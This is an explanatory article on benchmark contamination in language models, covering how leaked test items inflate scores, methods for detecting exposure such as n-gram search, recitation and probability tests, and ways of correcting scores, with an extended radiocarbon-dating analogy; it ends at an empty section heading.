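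A model that has seen no news from after its cutoff can still have trained on material from a later benchmark. To fine-tune their models, Kelly and colleagues took existing collections of examples and removed those that refer to events after each model's cutoff. From one collection of 50,000 mathematics examples, which has "gsm8k" in its name, the filter removed only 228, because math word problems rarely refer to dated events. The fine-tuned model for 2013 has therefore probably trained on material derived from GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021. Their base models don't have this problem.

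### The score that nobody can observe

Suppose a clean reference model scores 40 on a benchmark, and a stronger, later model that may have trained on some of the questions scores 85. Two different situations could produce these scores (all the numbers are invented).

| | Little inflation | Large inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's score | 40 | 40 |
| Later model's observed score | 85 | 85 |
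| Later model's clean score | 83 | 65 |
| Later model's inflation | 2 | 20 |

The reference model's score is accurate in both columns, and testing that model more thoroughly wouldn't help anyone choose between them. To measure how much the later model's score is inflated, we would need to know what that model would score if it hadn't seen the benchmark, and nobody has trained an unexposed version of it.

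Adding more reference models doesn't solve this by itself. If three clean generations scored 40, 50 and 60, extrapolating gives 70 for the next. A higher score could come from inflation or from a real advance in training methods. Any estimate of inflation made this way depends on an assumption about how fast clean scores would have risen.

Radiocarbon laboratories can infer how much carbon-14 a sample started with because plants share the same air. But AI models have no common benchmark score that they would all get without contamination, because developers try to raise that score with each new model.

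*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring lookahead bias by comparing the chat version of ChronoGPT with an ordinary model of similar size, such as Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat. But if the ordinary model is better for unrelated reasons, its lead will overstate the bias, and if it is worse, the comparison may miss the bias entirely.

### When a twin helps

A twin can supply the missing score if it has the same design and training as the later model and its data differs only in lacking the benchmark. In the invented example, a twin that scored 65 would show that the later model's score was inflated by 20 points. Chai, Yu and Sakuma came close to making such a twin when they fine-tuned two copies of a Llama-3 model, one with leaked MMLU items and one without. The talkie pair and the DatedGPT series come less close because their training data differs in many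 other ways.

To make a twin, the developer also has to remove reworded copies of the questions, and standard filters miss nearly all of them. If some remain, they inflate the twin's score too, and the difference between the two models' scores understates the inflation. The developer should replace the deleted text with the same amount of unrelated text, so that both models get equal training.

Chance differences between training runs are another source of error. If scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one exposed model and one twin has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. Training four of each and comparing their averages would halve that margin.

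Training a small reference model takes a modest amount of computation. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for each DatedGPT model. A model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data would need roughly 10,000 times as much computation, or 20 million A100 hours. For the largest models, only the developer could realistically train a complete twin, and few developers would pay for that just to correct a benchmark score.

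If the questions entered late in training, the developer can use less compute by returning to the last checkpoint before they appeared and repeating only the remaining stages without them. For example, the exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement-learning portion. Repeating that stage without them would give a useful twin, although any copies in the pretraining data would affect both models.

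Public training data would let outsiders do this work. They could search the data for each question, count the copies, remove them and retrain. They could also check the dates of individual documents, as Luo and colleagues did when they traced TypewriterLM's leaks. Kelly and colleagues have published their training data, code and yearly checkpoints. In May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, offered the weights but no datasets. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) had hoped that the team would release the corpus, since it is out of copyright. Until the team does, outsiders can check talkie for leaks only by asking it questions.

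Models with public data are usually much smaller than the commercial models whose scores are in dispute. A larger model tends to memorise more from each copy of a question, which increases inflation, but it also answers more questions correctly without having memorised them, which leaves less room for inflation. Twins of several sizes could show the net effect in small models, but applying the result to a commercial model would still mean extrapolating beyond the sizes tested.

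## Testing whether a later model has seen the questions

A twin model would show how much a leaked benchmark raised a later model's score, but usually only the developer can train one. Other evaluators can at least look for signs that the model was trained on the questions. The tests they can use depend on what the developer has made available.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Searching the training data for the questions | The training data |
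| Checking whether the model writes out test questions it wasn't given | A base model (one without post-training) that the tester can run |
| Changing familiar tasks, or looking for rules that the instructions left out | Ordinary use of the model, and the benchmark's grading code |
| Comparing the probabilities the model gives to different texts | The model's probability for each token |

The table lists the tests from most to least direct evidence, and any of them can give a false alarm. Radiocarbon laboratories have a similar problem because handling a sample can add modern carbon. They measure "blanks", samples so old that no carbon-14 should remain, and attribute any they find to their own procedure. A reference model from before the benchmark's date can serve as a blank here. If a test flags this model, it is detecting something other than exposure to the questions.

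### Searching the training data

Most developers who search their data for test questions look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A program lists every n-gram in the benchmark and checks whether any of them appear in each training document. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, uses 13-token n-grams and flags a training task if it shares at least one with the benchmark.

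Small edits can defeat this kind of search. A question of 20 words contains eight 13-grams, and all eight include the tenth word, so replacing that word leaves nothing to match. A search for 8-grams would still find five of the original thirteen, but changing the eighth and sixteenth words instead would remove all of them. Very short n-grams are harder to evade, but they start to match ordinary phrases by chance.

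*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) applies the 13-gram rule to synthetic textbooks and calls its counts upper bounds on leakage, because a document can share a 13-word sequence with a test item without containing the whole item. But they are upper bounds only on verbatim leakage, since the search can't find paraphrases.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a more careful version. The program looks for a shared run of eight tokens, then extends the match token by token. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and short questions must match more closely than long ones. A document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies both the question and the answer. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

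They found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any dataset. But 117,227 of the matches were with MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, an average of around eight matches per question. So even when only a small percentage of documents is contaminated, many questions may have leaked.

The developers acknowledge that their search can't find translated items, and their data includes machine-translated question-and-answer pairs in nine languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus in 36 languages, avoids part of this problem because its developers searched the English originals before translating them.

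The chipmaker NVIDIA used a broader search on the post-training data for its latest models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a first stage that combines n-grams with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it can match texts that share few words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reviews the twenty or so closest candidates for each benchmark question and judges whether training on each text would give an unfair advantage.

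NVIDIA tested this system on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a test of work in a command-line terminal). It altered every question in 13 ways, each at four strengths. N-gram matching alone found about a quarter of the altered copies. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, embeddings alone found 61.2% and the judge alone found 87.5%. The table shows the percentage that the three methods found together for some of the changes.

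| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6 | 63.1 |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words left out | 67.1 | 55.3 |

NVIDIA found altered questions in its real data too. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark, had a match. Some of the matching texts were in Chinese, and some had an answer derived from the original one, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

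The system may miss some copies of a question that has a great many, because the judge checks only the candidates that the first stage selects. The search also covers only the post-training data. Nemotron 3.5 Super started as an earlier NVIDIA model and was then trained on the output of a larger one, so it could still retain test questions from those stages.

A wider search can also delete too much. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, examined 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, about 1.7 million items. With embeddings alone and a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled deletions were different problems wrongly flagged as matches. No threshold up to 0.98 brought the share of correct deletions to Xin's target of 90%. NVIDIA had almost no false alarms in its test, but its uncontaminated examples came from other benchmarks, and a real mathematics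 collection probably contains many more near misses. Xin and NVIDIA may also define contamination differently, since NVIDIA's judge can count a problem as contaminating if it differs from the test question only in its numbers.

The most direct way to measure exposure is to search the model's training data for near-exact copies of the benchmark questions and count the matches. A match shows that the model was exposed to that question. Finding no matches rules out close copies in the text that the developer searched, but paraphrases may remain. For most commercial models, outsiders can't repeat the search and have to trust the developer's account.

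### Getting a model to recite the test

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Evaluators usually give it a few solved examples and a test question, and stop it once it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by letting them keep writing after their answers and checking whether the extra text contained other questions from the same test.

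They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together and word for word apart from capitals and spacing. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program didn't count. They also excluded items that were already in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of each test that leaked.

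| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

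ERNIE reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and DeepSeek reproduced 15. In one run on OpenBookQA, 14 of the next 15 questions ERNIE wrote were complete matches.

The WinoGrande figures are a false alarm, because that benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, such as a sentence about which of two surgeons got the easier cases and the same sentence with "harder". A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. All four models score about the same on WinoGrande, including the two that recited little else, and a clean reference model presumably would too. DROP, a reading test, may have a milder form of this problem. The four models reproduced 1.9% to 3.3% of it, and because it has several questions about each passage, a model could copy the passage from its prompt and happen to write another of the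 real questions.

The strict rule also misses a lot of contamination. HumanEval+ poses largely the same problems as HumanEval but with different reference programs, which probably explains why ERNIE's leakage on it is only 6.1%. A model that had learned every HumanEval problem from paraphrases would show zero leakage under this rule.

Outside cases like WinoGrande, complete recitation is strong evidence that the model saw the recited items in training, and the number of these items is a minimum for how many it saw. The researchers also use these counts to calculate an adjusted "Anti-Hack" score. They note that a count of zero means only that this way of prompting produced no match. A model can benefit from seeing a question in training without being able to recite it in full.

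The test is less practical for finished commercial models, because post-training teaches them to answer and stop. Questioning the model directly sometimes works instead. OpenAI got parts of SWE-bench Verified's solutions from three such models this way.

### Changed tasks

Evaluators can also change a familiar task and see whether the model adapts. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in MaxxBench, published on 20 October 2026, using tasks from DeepSWE. In DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark, agents add features to software. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists it among the likely replacements for the SWE-bench tests. For MaxxBench, they changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. Small changes, such as requiring lowercase file names, sharply lowered many agents' scores.

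*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the two versions were separate sets of 89 tasks with one attempt at each, the 95% margin on these drops would be 12 to 13 points. The true margin should be smaller because the changed tasks are based on the original ones and the models had two to four attempts at each, so the drops are probably real.

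The cause of these losses is less clear. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any agent, which would fit well with two different models losing nearly the same amount. A capable model from before DeepSWE could serve as the blank. If it also lost about 14 points, the added difficulty would be enough to explain the whole loss, just as GPT-2 XL's lower score on the rewritten HellaSwag questions was enough to account for Qwen's. Practice on similar tasks is another possible cause. A model trained on thousands of exercises in the style of DeepSWE may respond as it did in training and miss an unusual instruction, even if it never saw the test itself.

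A drop on changed tasks, like post-cutoff decay, therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove exposure. A steady score is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. Chai, Yu and Sakuma's contaminated model kept nearly all its advantage on reworded questions, so an evaluator who relied on rewording would have missed the contamination.

### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

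What a model writes while working on a task can be better evidence than its score that it has seen the task before. Many agent benchmarks grade the result with hidden tests, and sometimes those tests enforce a rule that the instructions don't mention. A model that states such a rule has either guessed it or learned it in training.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported on 3 November 2026 that in 23.3% of its Terminal-Bench attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

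A replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a similar but smaller difference. Each model attempted each task once, and another language model checked the reasoning from each attempt for hidden rules. The checker found them in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. If the two models were equally likely to state such rules, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

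This evidence is stronger the more arbitrary the rule is. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on them could come close without having seen the test. In another task, K3.1 Pro considered an extra calculation step and gave a physical reason for it, but left it out because of a prohibition that appears nowhere in its instructions. Its answer passed the hidden test, and guessing is a much less likely explanation for this than for the vocal ranges.

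The six tasks on which K3 listed hidden rules may be cases of exposure, lucky guesses or errors by the checker. A model trained before the benchmark existed would help separate these, since it could only guess.

If a model repeatedly outputs arbitrary rules from the hidden tests, it was very probably trained on those tests, on text derived from them or on the tasks themselves. All three count as exposure. Reinforcement learning on the tasks can teach a rule without showing the model any test code, because attempts that break the rule get no reward. If a model outputs no hidden rules, the evaluator learns very little, because many tasks have none and the model may reproduce a solution it was trained on without mentioning how the benchmark grades it.

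### Measuring whether examples still help

The remaining tests look for statistical traces of training in the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the newest, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It relies on the fact that a language model usually predicts a text better after seeing an example of the same kind. For example, a few school mathematics problems make the wording of the next one easier to predict. If the model was already trained on the dataset, an example from it adds little and may even disrupt the model's memory of the text that follows.

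For each item *x* in a dataset, the tester measures the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once with the item alone and once with another item from the dataset in front of it. The difference is

**Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it**

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative, meaning that the example made the prediction worse. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for example when their items are so varied that one doesn't help predict another. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, and a model from before the dataset existed would be the most informative to include.

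CoDeC was tested on models with public training data. A dataset that a model had trained on scored higher than one it hadn't 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so the method suits small benchmarks.

These results are of limited use for benchmarks because the seen and unseen datasets were different collections of text, such as parts of a training corpus and recently published news. An evaluator usually needs to know whether a model trained on the test questions or only on similar ones. CoDeC can't separate these cases well. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions outside the training set. They state that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data.

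This matters for benchmarks such as GSM8K, which come with public training questions that developers are free to use. A model trained only on those questions may also get a high CoDeC score on the test questions, even though, by the definition used here, it has had practice but no exposure to the test.

### How often the statistical tests are right

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, in cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the data. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Their results add up to the following totals by method, counting inconclusive results as incorrect.

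| Method | What it compares | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect items with similar items that the model hasn't seen | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The real endings of texts with endings that another model wrote | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | Each item's probability with and without an example | 71 of 144 (49%) |

As its design would suggest, CoDeC failed to distinguish the portion of the Pile that the Pythia models trained on from a portion held back for testing. It flagged all 32 trials, 16 on each portion.

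Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs a second model to write convincing endings. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, that model wrote endings that a simple classifier could easily tell from real ones, and this difference hid any sign of memorisation. With nearly the full datasets, the method got 23 of 32 cases right instead of 12, but few benchmarks have that much text.

LLM Dataset Inference did best. It calculates several measures of how familiar each item is to the model and uses half of the data to learn how to combine them. It then uses the other half to test whether the suspect items look more familiar than the unseen ones. The unseen items must be of the same kind as the suspect ones. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a benchmark's test questions as the unseen items, the method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP,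 probably because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty or style. Of 18 results on OLMo 2, 12 were correct, compared with the 15 that would have been correct if the answer had always been "not trained".

A randomly drawn sealed set would fix this weakness by supplying the comparable unseen items that the method requires. The set would have to be large, since the study used about 250 items on each side to train the method and at least 1,000 to run the final test. The method flags a model when a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. About one clean model in ten would therefore be flagged, so a benchmark that tests dozens of models needs a stricter threshold.

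Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the tests to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data isn't public. Google's Gemma 3 models had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the others, and they were the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those questions. The comparison can help identify an unusual model, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it was trained on the questions.

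### What a negative result is worth

Results on medical models show how weak a negative can be. Seven models had trained on two collections of medical exam questions, which makes 14 cases for a test to find. LLM Dataset Inference found four of them and gave no false alarms on the held-out questions. Suppose another model has an even chance of having trained on one of these collections. If the method finds 4 cases in 14 and never flags a clean model, the chance that the model is contaminated after a negative result is

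**(10/14) ÷ (10/14 + 1) ≈ 42%**

The test has lowered the chance from 50% to 42%, which is hardly enough to call the model clean.

Detection may be less reliable for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten detection methods on such models and found that in some cases most did little better than guessing, even though contamination had greatly raised the scores. A negative result also applies only to the version of the model tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that detection methods can't certify that a model will stay uncontaminated, and the next round of training may add the questions.

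An evaluator can therefore use these tests to rule out a model as a clean reference, for example because it reproduces HumanEval problems, but not to approve one. A model that passes every test may still have been trained on the questions, so the evaluator has to justify using it by the date its training data ends.

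## Correcting a score when exposure is partial or unknown

An evaluator can have good evidence that a model trained on a benchmark and still not know how much this raised its score. A single sample contaminated with carbon from another source is a closer parallel than the changing atmosphere, which affected everything that grew in the same year. Laboratories routinely correct such samples with an equation that also applies to benchmarks, although most of the measurements they put into it do not carry over.

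### Foreign carbon in a sample

If a share *p* of the carbon in a sample is foreign, the laboratory measures a weighted average:

**observed F14C = (1 − p) × true F14C + p × contaminant's F14C**

Suppose 1% of a sample's carbon is modern contamination, with an F14C of 1. A 50,000-year-old sample has a true F14C of about 0.002, so the contaminant supplies more than four-fifths of the measured carbon-14, and the age formula gives about 35,600 years. In a 5,000-year-old sample, the same contamination raises F14C from 0.537 to 0.541 and lowers the calculated age by only about 70 years. A sample with none of its original carbon-14 left would look about 37,000 years old, as Bird and colleagues note.

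Foreign carbon with no carbon-14 has a steadier effect, since 1% of it makes a sample of any age look about 80 years too old. *The significance of petroleum bitumen in ancient Egyptian mummies* uses this to estimate how much bitumen embalmers put into their balms. Bitumen has no carbon-14, so a balm containing it looks older than the mummy's wrappings, and the difference in age gives *p*.

Comparing a contaminated sample with the 1950 reference gives an accurate F14C for the mixture of original material and contaminant, but not for the original material alone, so the laboratory cleans the sample first. *Exploring different methods of cellulose extraction for 14C dating* compared three ways of cleaning wood. On three pieces with known tree-ring dates, all the methods gave date ranges that included the true date. On a sample with almost no carbon-14 left, one method gave an F14C of 0.00290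 and the other two gave 0.00265, a difference of about 700 years in calculated age.

Cleaning and measuring a sample add a little carbon, which laboratories estimate with blanks. According to *Humans experienced abrupt environmental changes at White Sands*, a good blank should be as similar as possible to the sample and go through the same procedure. Extracting pollen takes far more processing than preparing most other materials, so the researchers used ancient pollen from a site in Colorado as their blank.

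One blank shows how much carbon-14 the procedure adds, but not how much carbon. *Deglacial release of petrogenic and permafrost carbon from the Canadian Arctic* describes a fuller check with two known materials, a shale with an F14C of 0 and modern apple peel with an F14C of 1.029. Any carbon-14 in the shale result must come from the procedure. The change in the apple peel's F14C then shows how much foreign carbon there is, so the two results together give both its amount and its F14C. The laboratory can now solve the mixing equation for the true value, as *Isolation of Underivatized Amino Acids for Radiocarbon Analysis* does:

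**true F14C = (observed F14C − p × contaminant's F14C) ÷ (1 − p)**

The correction is least reliable for tiny samples. According to Currie's history of the method, processing adds 1 to 15 micrograms of carbon or more, which can exceed the weight of the sample.

### The same equation for a benchmark

For a benchmark, let *S* be the observed score, *p* the exposure, *c* the clean score and *m* the model's score on the items it has seen. If seen and unseen items are equally hard, and exposure doesn't change the score on the unseen ones, then

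**S = (1 − p)c + pm**

and therefore

**c = (S − pm) ÷ (1 − p)**

Inflation, *S* − *c*, equals *p*(*m* − *c*). The table applies this formula to a model that has an observed score of 0.80 and gets every seen item right.

| Exposure (*p*) | Clean score (*c*) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

All three rows fit the same observed score. Testing the model on more items would make *S* more precise but still leave one equation with three unknowns. Even an exact value for *p* isn't enough to determine the clean score. At an exposure of 0.6, that score is 0.50 if the model gets all the seen items right and about 0.73 if it gets 85% of them right.

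An evaluator can still calculate a range. If exposure never lowers a score and *p* is at most some limit *P*, then

**(S − P) ÷ (1 − P) ≤ c ≤ S**

With an observed score of 0.80 and an exposure of at most 0.3, the clean score is between 0.71 and 0.80. This range assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard. Without that assumption, the model might have failed every seen item if it hadn't seen them before, so the lower limit drops to *S* − *P*, which is 0.50.

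Unfortunately, the range requires a maximum for exposure, and tests such as recitation give only a minimum.

### Marking leaked items wrong

The simplest published correction is the Anti-Hack score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. The researchers recalculated each benchmark score, marking every recited item wrong and keeping the total number of items the same. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the Baidu model that recited most of the items in several tests, dropped from first to last among the four models tested, as its average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6.

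The published scores and leak rates can also be used to calculate how well ERNIE did on the items it recited and, separately, on the others. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Observed score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 |
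| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |

High exposure doesn't always inflate a score by much. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems but did only slightly better on those than on the rest. If the other 263 or so problems were unseen and equally hard, the clean score is about 86%, with a margin of error of 4 points, and inflation is about 5 points, compared with the 74 points implied by the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE also got about 80 of the recited problems wrong, so a model can recite an answer and still get the problem wrong.

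On HumanEval, the Anti-Hack score is 3.7% because ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems. It solved all six of the others, so these results give no reason to think a clean version would have scored near 3.7%. But six problems are too few for a good estimate, because a model with a true accuracy of 61% would solve all six about one time in twenty.

The GPQA result is much more suspicious. ERNIE scored 76% on the recited questions and 50% on the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead of 8 points may come entirely from questions it had seen. The recited questions may also be easier. Scoring the other three models on both groups would show whether the recited questions are easier.

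The Anti-Hack score also depends on what counts as a recited item. On HumanEval+, ERNIE's score falls from 84.8% to 78.7% under the strict rule, which counts an item only if the model recites both the question and the reference program. The score falls to 1.2% if reciting the question is enough.

The Anti-Hack score is better used as a lower limit. It is the score the model would have had without exposure if it had failed every item it recited. The observed score is the upper limit, provided that exposure never lowers the score. For GSM8K this gives a range from 17.2% to 91.2%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless for comparing models.

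Even this lower limit assumes that the model hasn't seen the undetected items, and detection is weak when the training data contains few copies of an item. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models whose makers had planted items from two benchmarks in the training data, with one copy of those from a medical question set and two copies of those from a test of everyday knowledge. Every detection method scored within a few points of chance.

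The mixing equation shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose ERNIE had also seen half of the GSM8K problems it didn't recite and scored 92% on those too. Its clean score would be about 80% instead of 86%. If it had seen three-quarters of them, the clean score would be just under 70%.

### Predicting a clean score from other models

Another approach is to predict what a clean model of similar ability would score. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published an early version, ConStat, in 2024. It compares the suspect model with reference models on both the suspect benchmark and a reference benchmark, according to Opoku and Banahene's summary in *CleanScore* (2026).

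The evaluator uses regression to fit a curve that predicts a reference model's score on the suspect benchmark from its score on the reference benchmark. Suppose models that score 70 on the reference benchmark usually score 75 on the suspect one. If a later model also scores 70 on the reference benchmark but 84 on the suspect one, its estimated inflation is 9 points.

This estimate assumes that the reference models have not trained on the suspect benchmark. If they have, the curve includes their inflation, and the method measures only how much more the later model's score is inflated. A model that scores unusually well on the suspect benchmark for legitimate reasons, such as more training on its format, will also look contaminated.

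Clean reference models are hard to find for popular benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of these, none of the models was old enough to be clean. A larger set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak. Two ways of averaging the GSM8K results in that set gave effects in opposite directions.

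Xiao and Cheng subtracted each model's accuracy on paraphrases from its accuracy on the original questions, then subtracted the same difference for a clean base model. They tested this on the ConStat team's released answers from 74 versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned with a known kind of exposure. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's public training questions, so the method did not count legitimate training as contamination.

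This result depended on the base model. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without a clean reference, an evaluator would have called all of these models contaminated.

The method failed when the leaked questions were paraphrases. Models trained on the paraphrases did relatively better on them, so their corrected gap was −9.1 points. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed the leak, with a gap of 33.4 points.

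Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on the paraphrases. No model moved more than three places. An evaluator who only wants to rank models of the same generation may therefore not need to correct the scores. But a dated reference is for comparing models of different generations, whose scores are less likely to be equally inflated. The comparison with paraphrases may also have missed some of the inflation.

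### Suppressing memorised answers

Chai, Yu and Sakuma try to get a clean score from the contaminated model itself. Their method, DeconIEP, slightly changes the numbers that represent each question's words inside the model, without changing the words themselves. A small helper network learns which changes make the model's answers resemble those of a less exposed reference model, usually the pretrained model that the contaminated one was built on. The evaluator then runs the benchmark with these changes applied.

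Chai and colleagues tested the method on models that had seen each leaked item one, three or five times. They rate it highly effective at removing inflation, with little loss of accuracy on clean items. They also tested an older method, TED, which samples many answers from a model and adjusts their distribution. The table shows its results for a Mistral model that had seen the leaked items three times.

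| Accuracy on leaked items (%) | Clean twin | Contaminated model | Contaminated model with TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 22.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.5 |

TED lowered the MMLU score far too much, to slightly below chance, and the TruthfulQA score too little. Without the uncontaminated copy of the model for comparison, nobody could have known whether each correction was too large or too small.

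DeconIEP trains its helper network to match the reference model, so it may remove part of any real improvement that the suspect model gained from fine-tuning. The method also requires the suspect model's weights and a less exposed version of the same model. For a base model such as ERNIE, whose pretraining data probably included the test items, the developer would have to supply an earlier checkpoint.

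### Planting test items in known doses

Researchers can measure score inflation directly by contaminating a model themselves. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small models on web text containing zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about the same as clean ones, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

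Every model trained on at least one copy of the benchmark had seen all of it, so its exposure was 100%, but inflation ranged from almost nothing to almost the entire score. In the mixing equation, *m* can therefore lie anywhere between the clean score and 1, depending on the number of copies.

The value of *m* also depends on what happens after the leak. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leaked problems in heavily contaminated models. Making the models' word choice more random during the test cut scores by a factor of up to 40 at high doses. An evaluator could therefore get very different values of *m* from the same model by changing that setting.

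When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, accuracy fell to about zero at every dose they report. Opoku and Banahene found almost the opposite. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 GSM8K problems, kept another 100 as controls, and repeated the training four times for each model. Relative to the controls, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked problems and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases of them. About 76% of the gain carried over to new wording (95% interval, 50% to 113%).

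Differences between the models may explain the conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues used models of at most 344 million parameters, which could solve almost no competition problems and so could only reproduce memorised solutions. Opoku and Banahene started with models that could already do some school mathematics. Their result agrees with the experiment by Chai and colleagues, in which a larger Mistral model kept all of its 44-point advantage on reworded MMLU items. For capable models, carry-over is probably the better assumption.

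If so, subtracting the score on reworded items removes only a small part of the inflation. Opoku and Banahene also compared original and reworded GSM8K problems for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which they had not contaminated. It scored 1.8 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the gap is at most about 5 points. If 76% of the inflation carries over to reworded items, the gap reflects only the other 24%, and the full inflation could be as high as 22 points. At the top of the 76% estimate's interval, all of the inflation carries over, so the comparison sets no upper limit.

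Planting items can also change a model's scores on items it hasn't seen. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the control problems after fine-tuning. In Chai and colleagues' experiment with MMLU, the contaminated Mistral model scored about 7 points higher on unseen items than the clean one. Accuracy on unseen items may therefore be higher or lower than the clean score, although the mixing equation assumes the two are equal.

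*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) adds two cautions about such experiments. In the study, researchers planted items from SQuAD, a reading test, as exact text, paraphrases, shuffled words or answers alone. The original model may already have seen SQuAD, so the paper claims to measure only the effect of the extra exposure. It also warns against changing the mix of seen and unseen items in a test and treating the result as the effect of a bigger leak. Changing the mix changes *p* for that test, but finding out how a bigger leak would change a model's answers requires training another model.

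### Calibrating a correction with planted items

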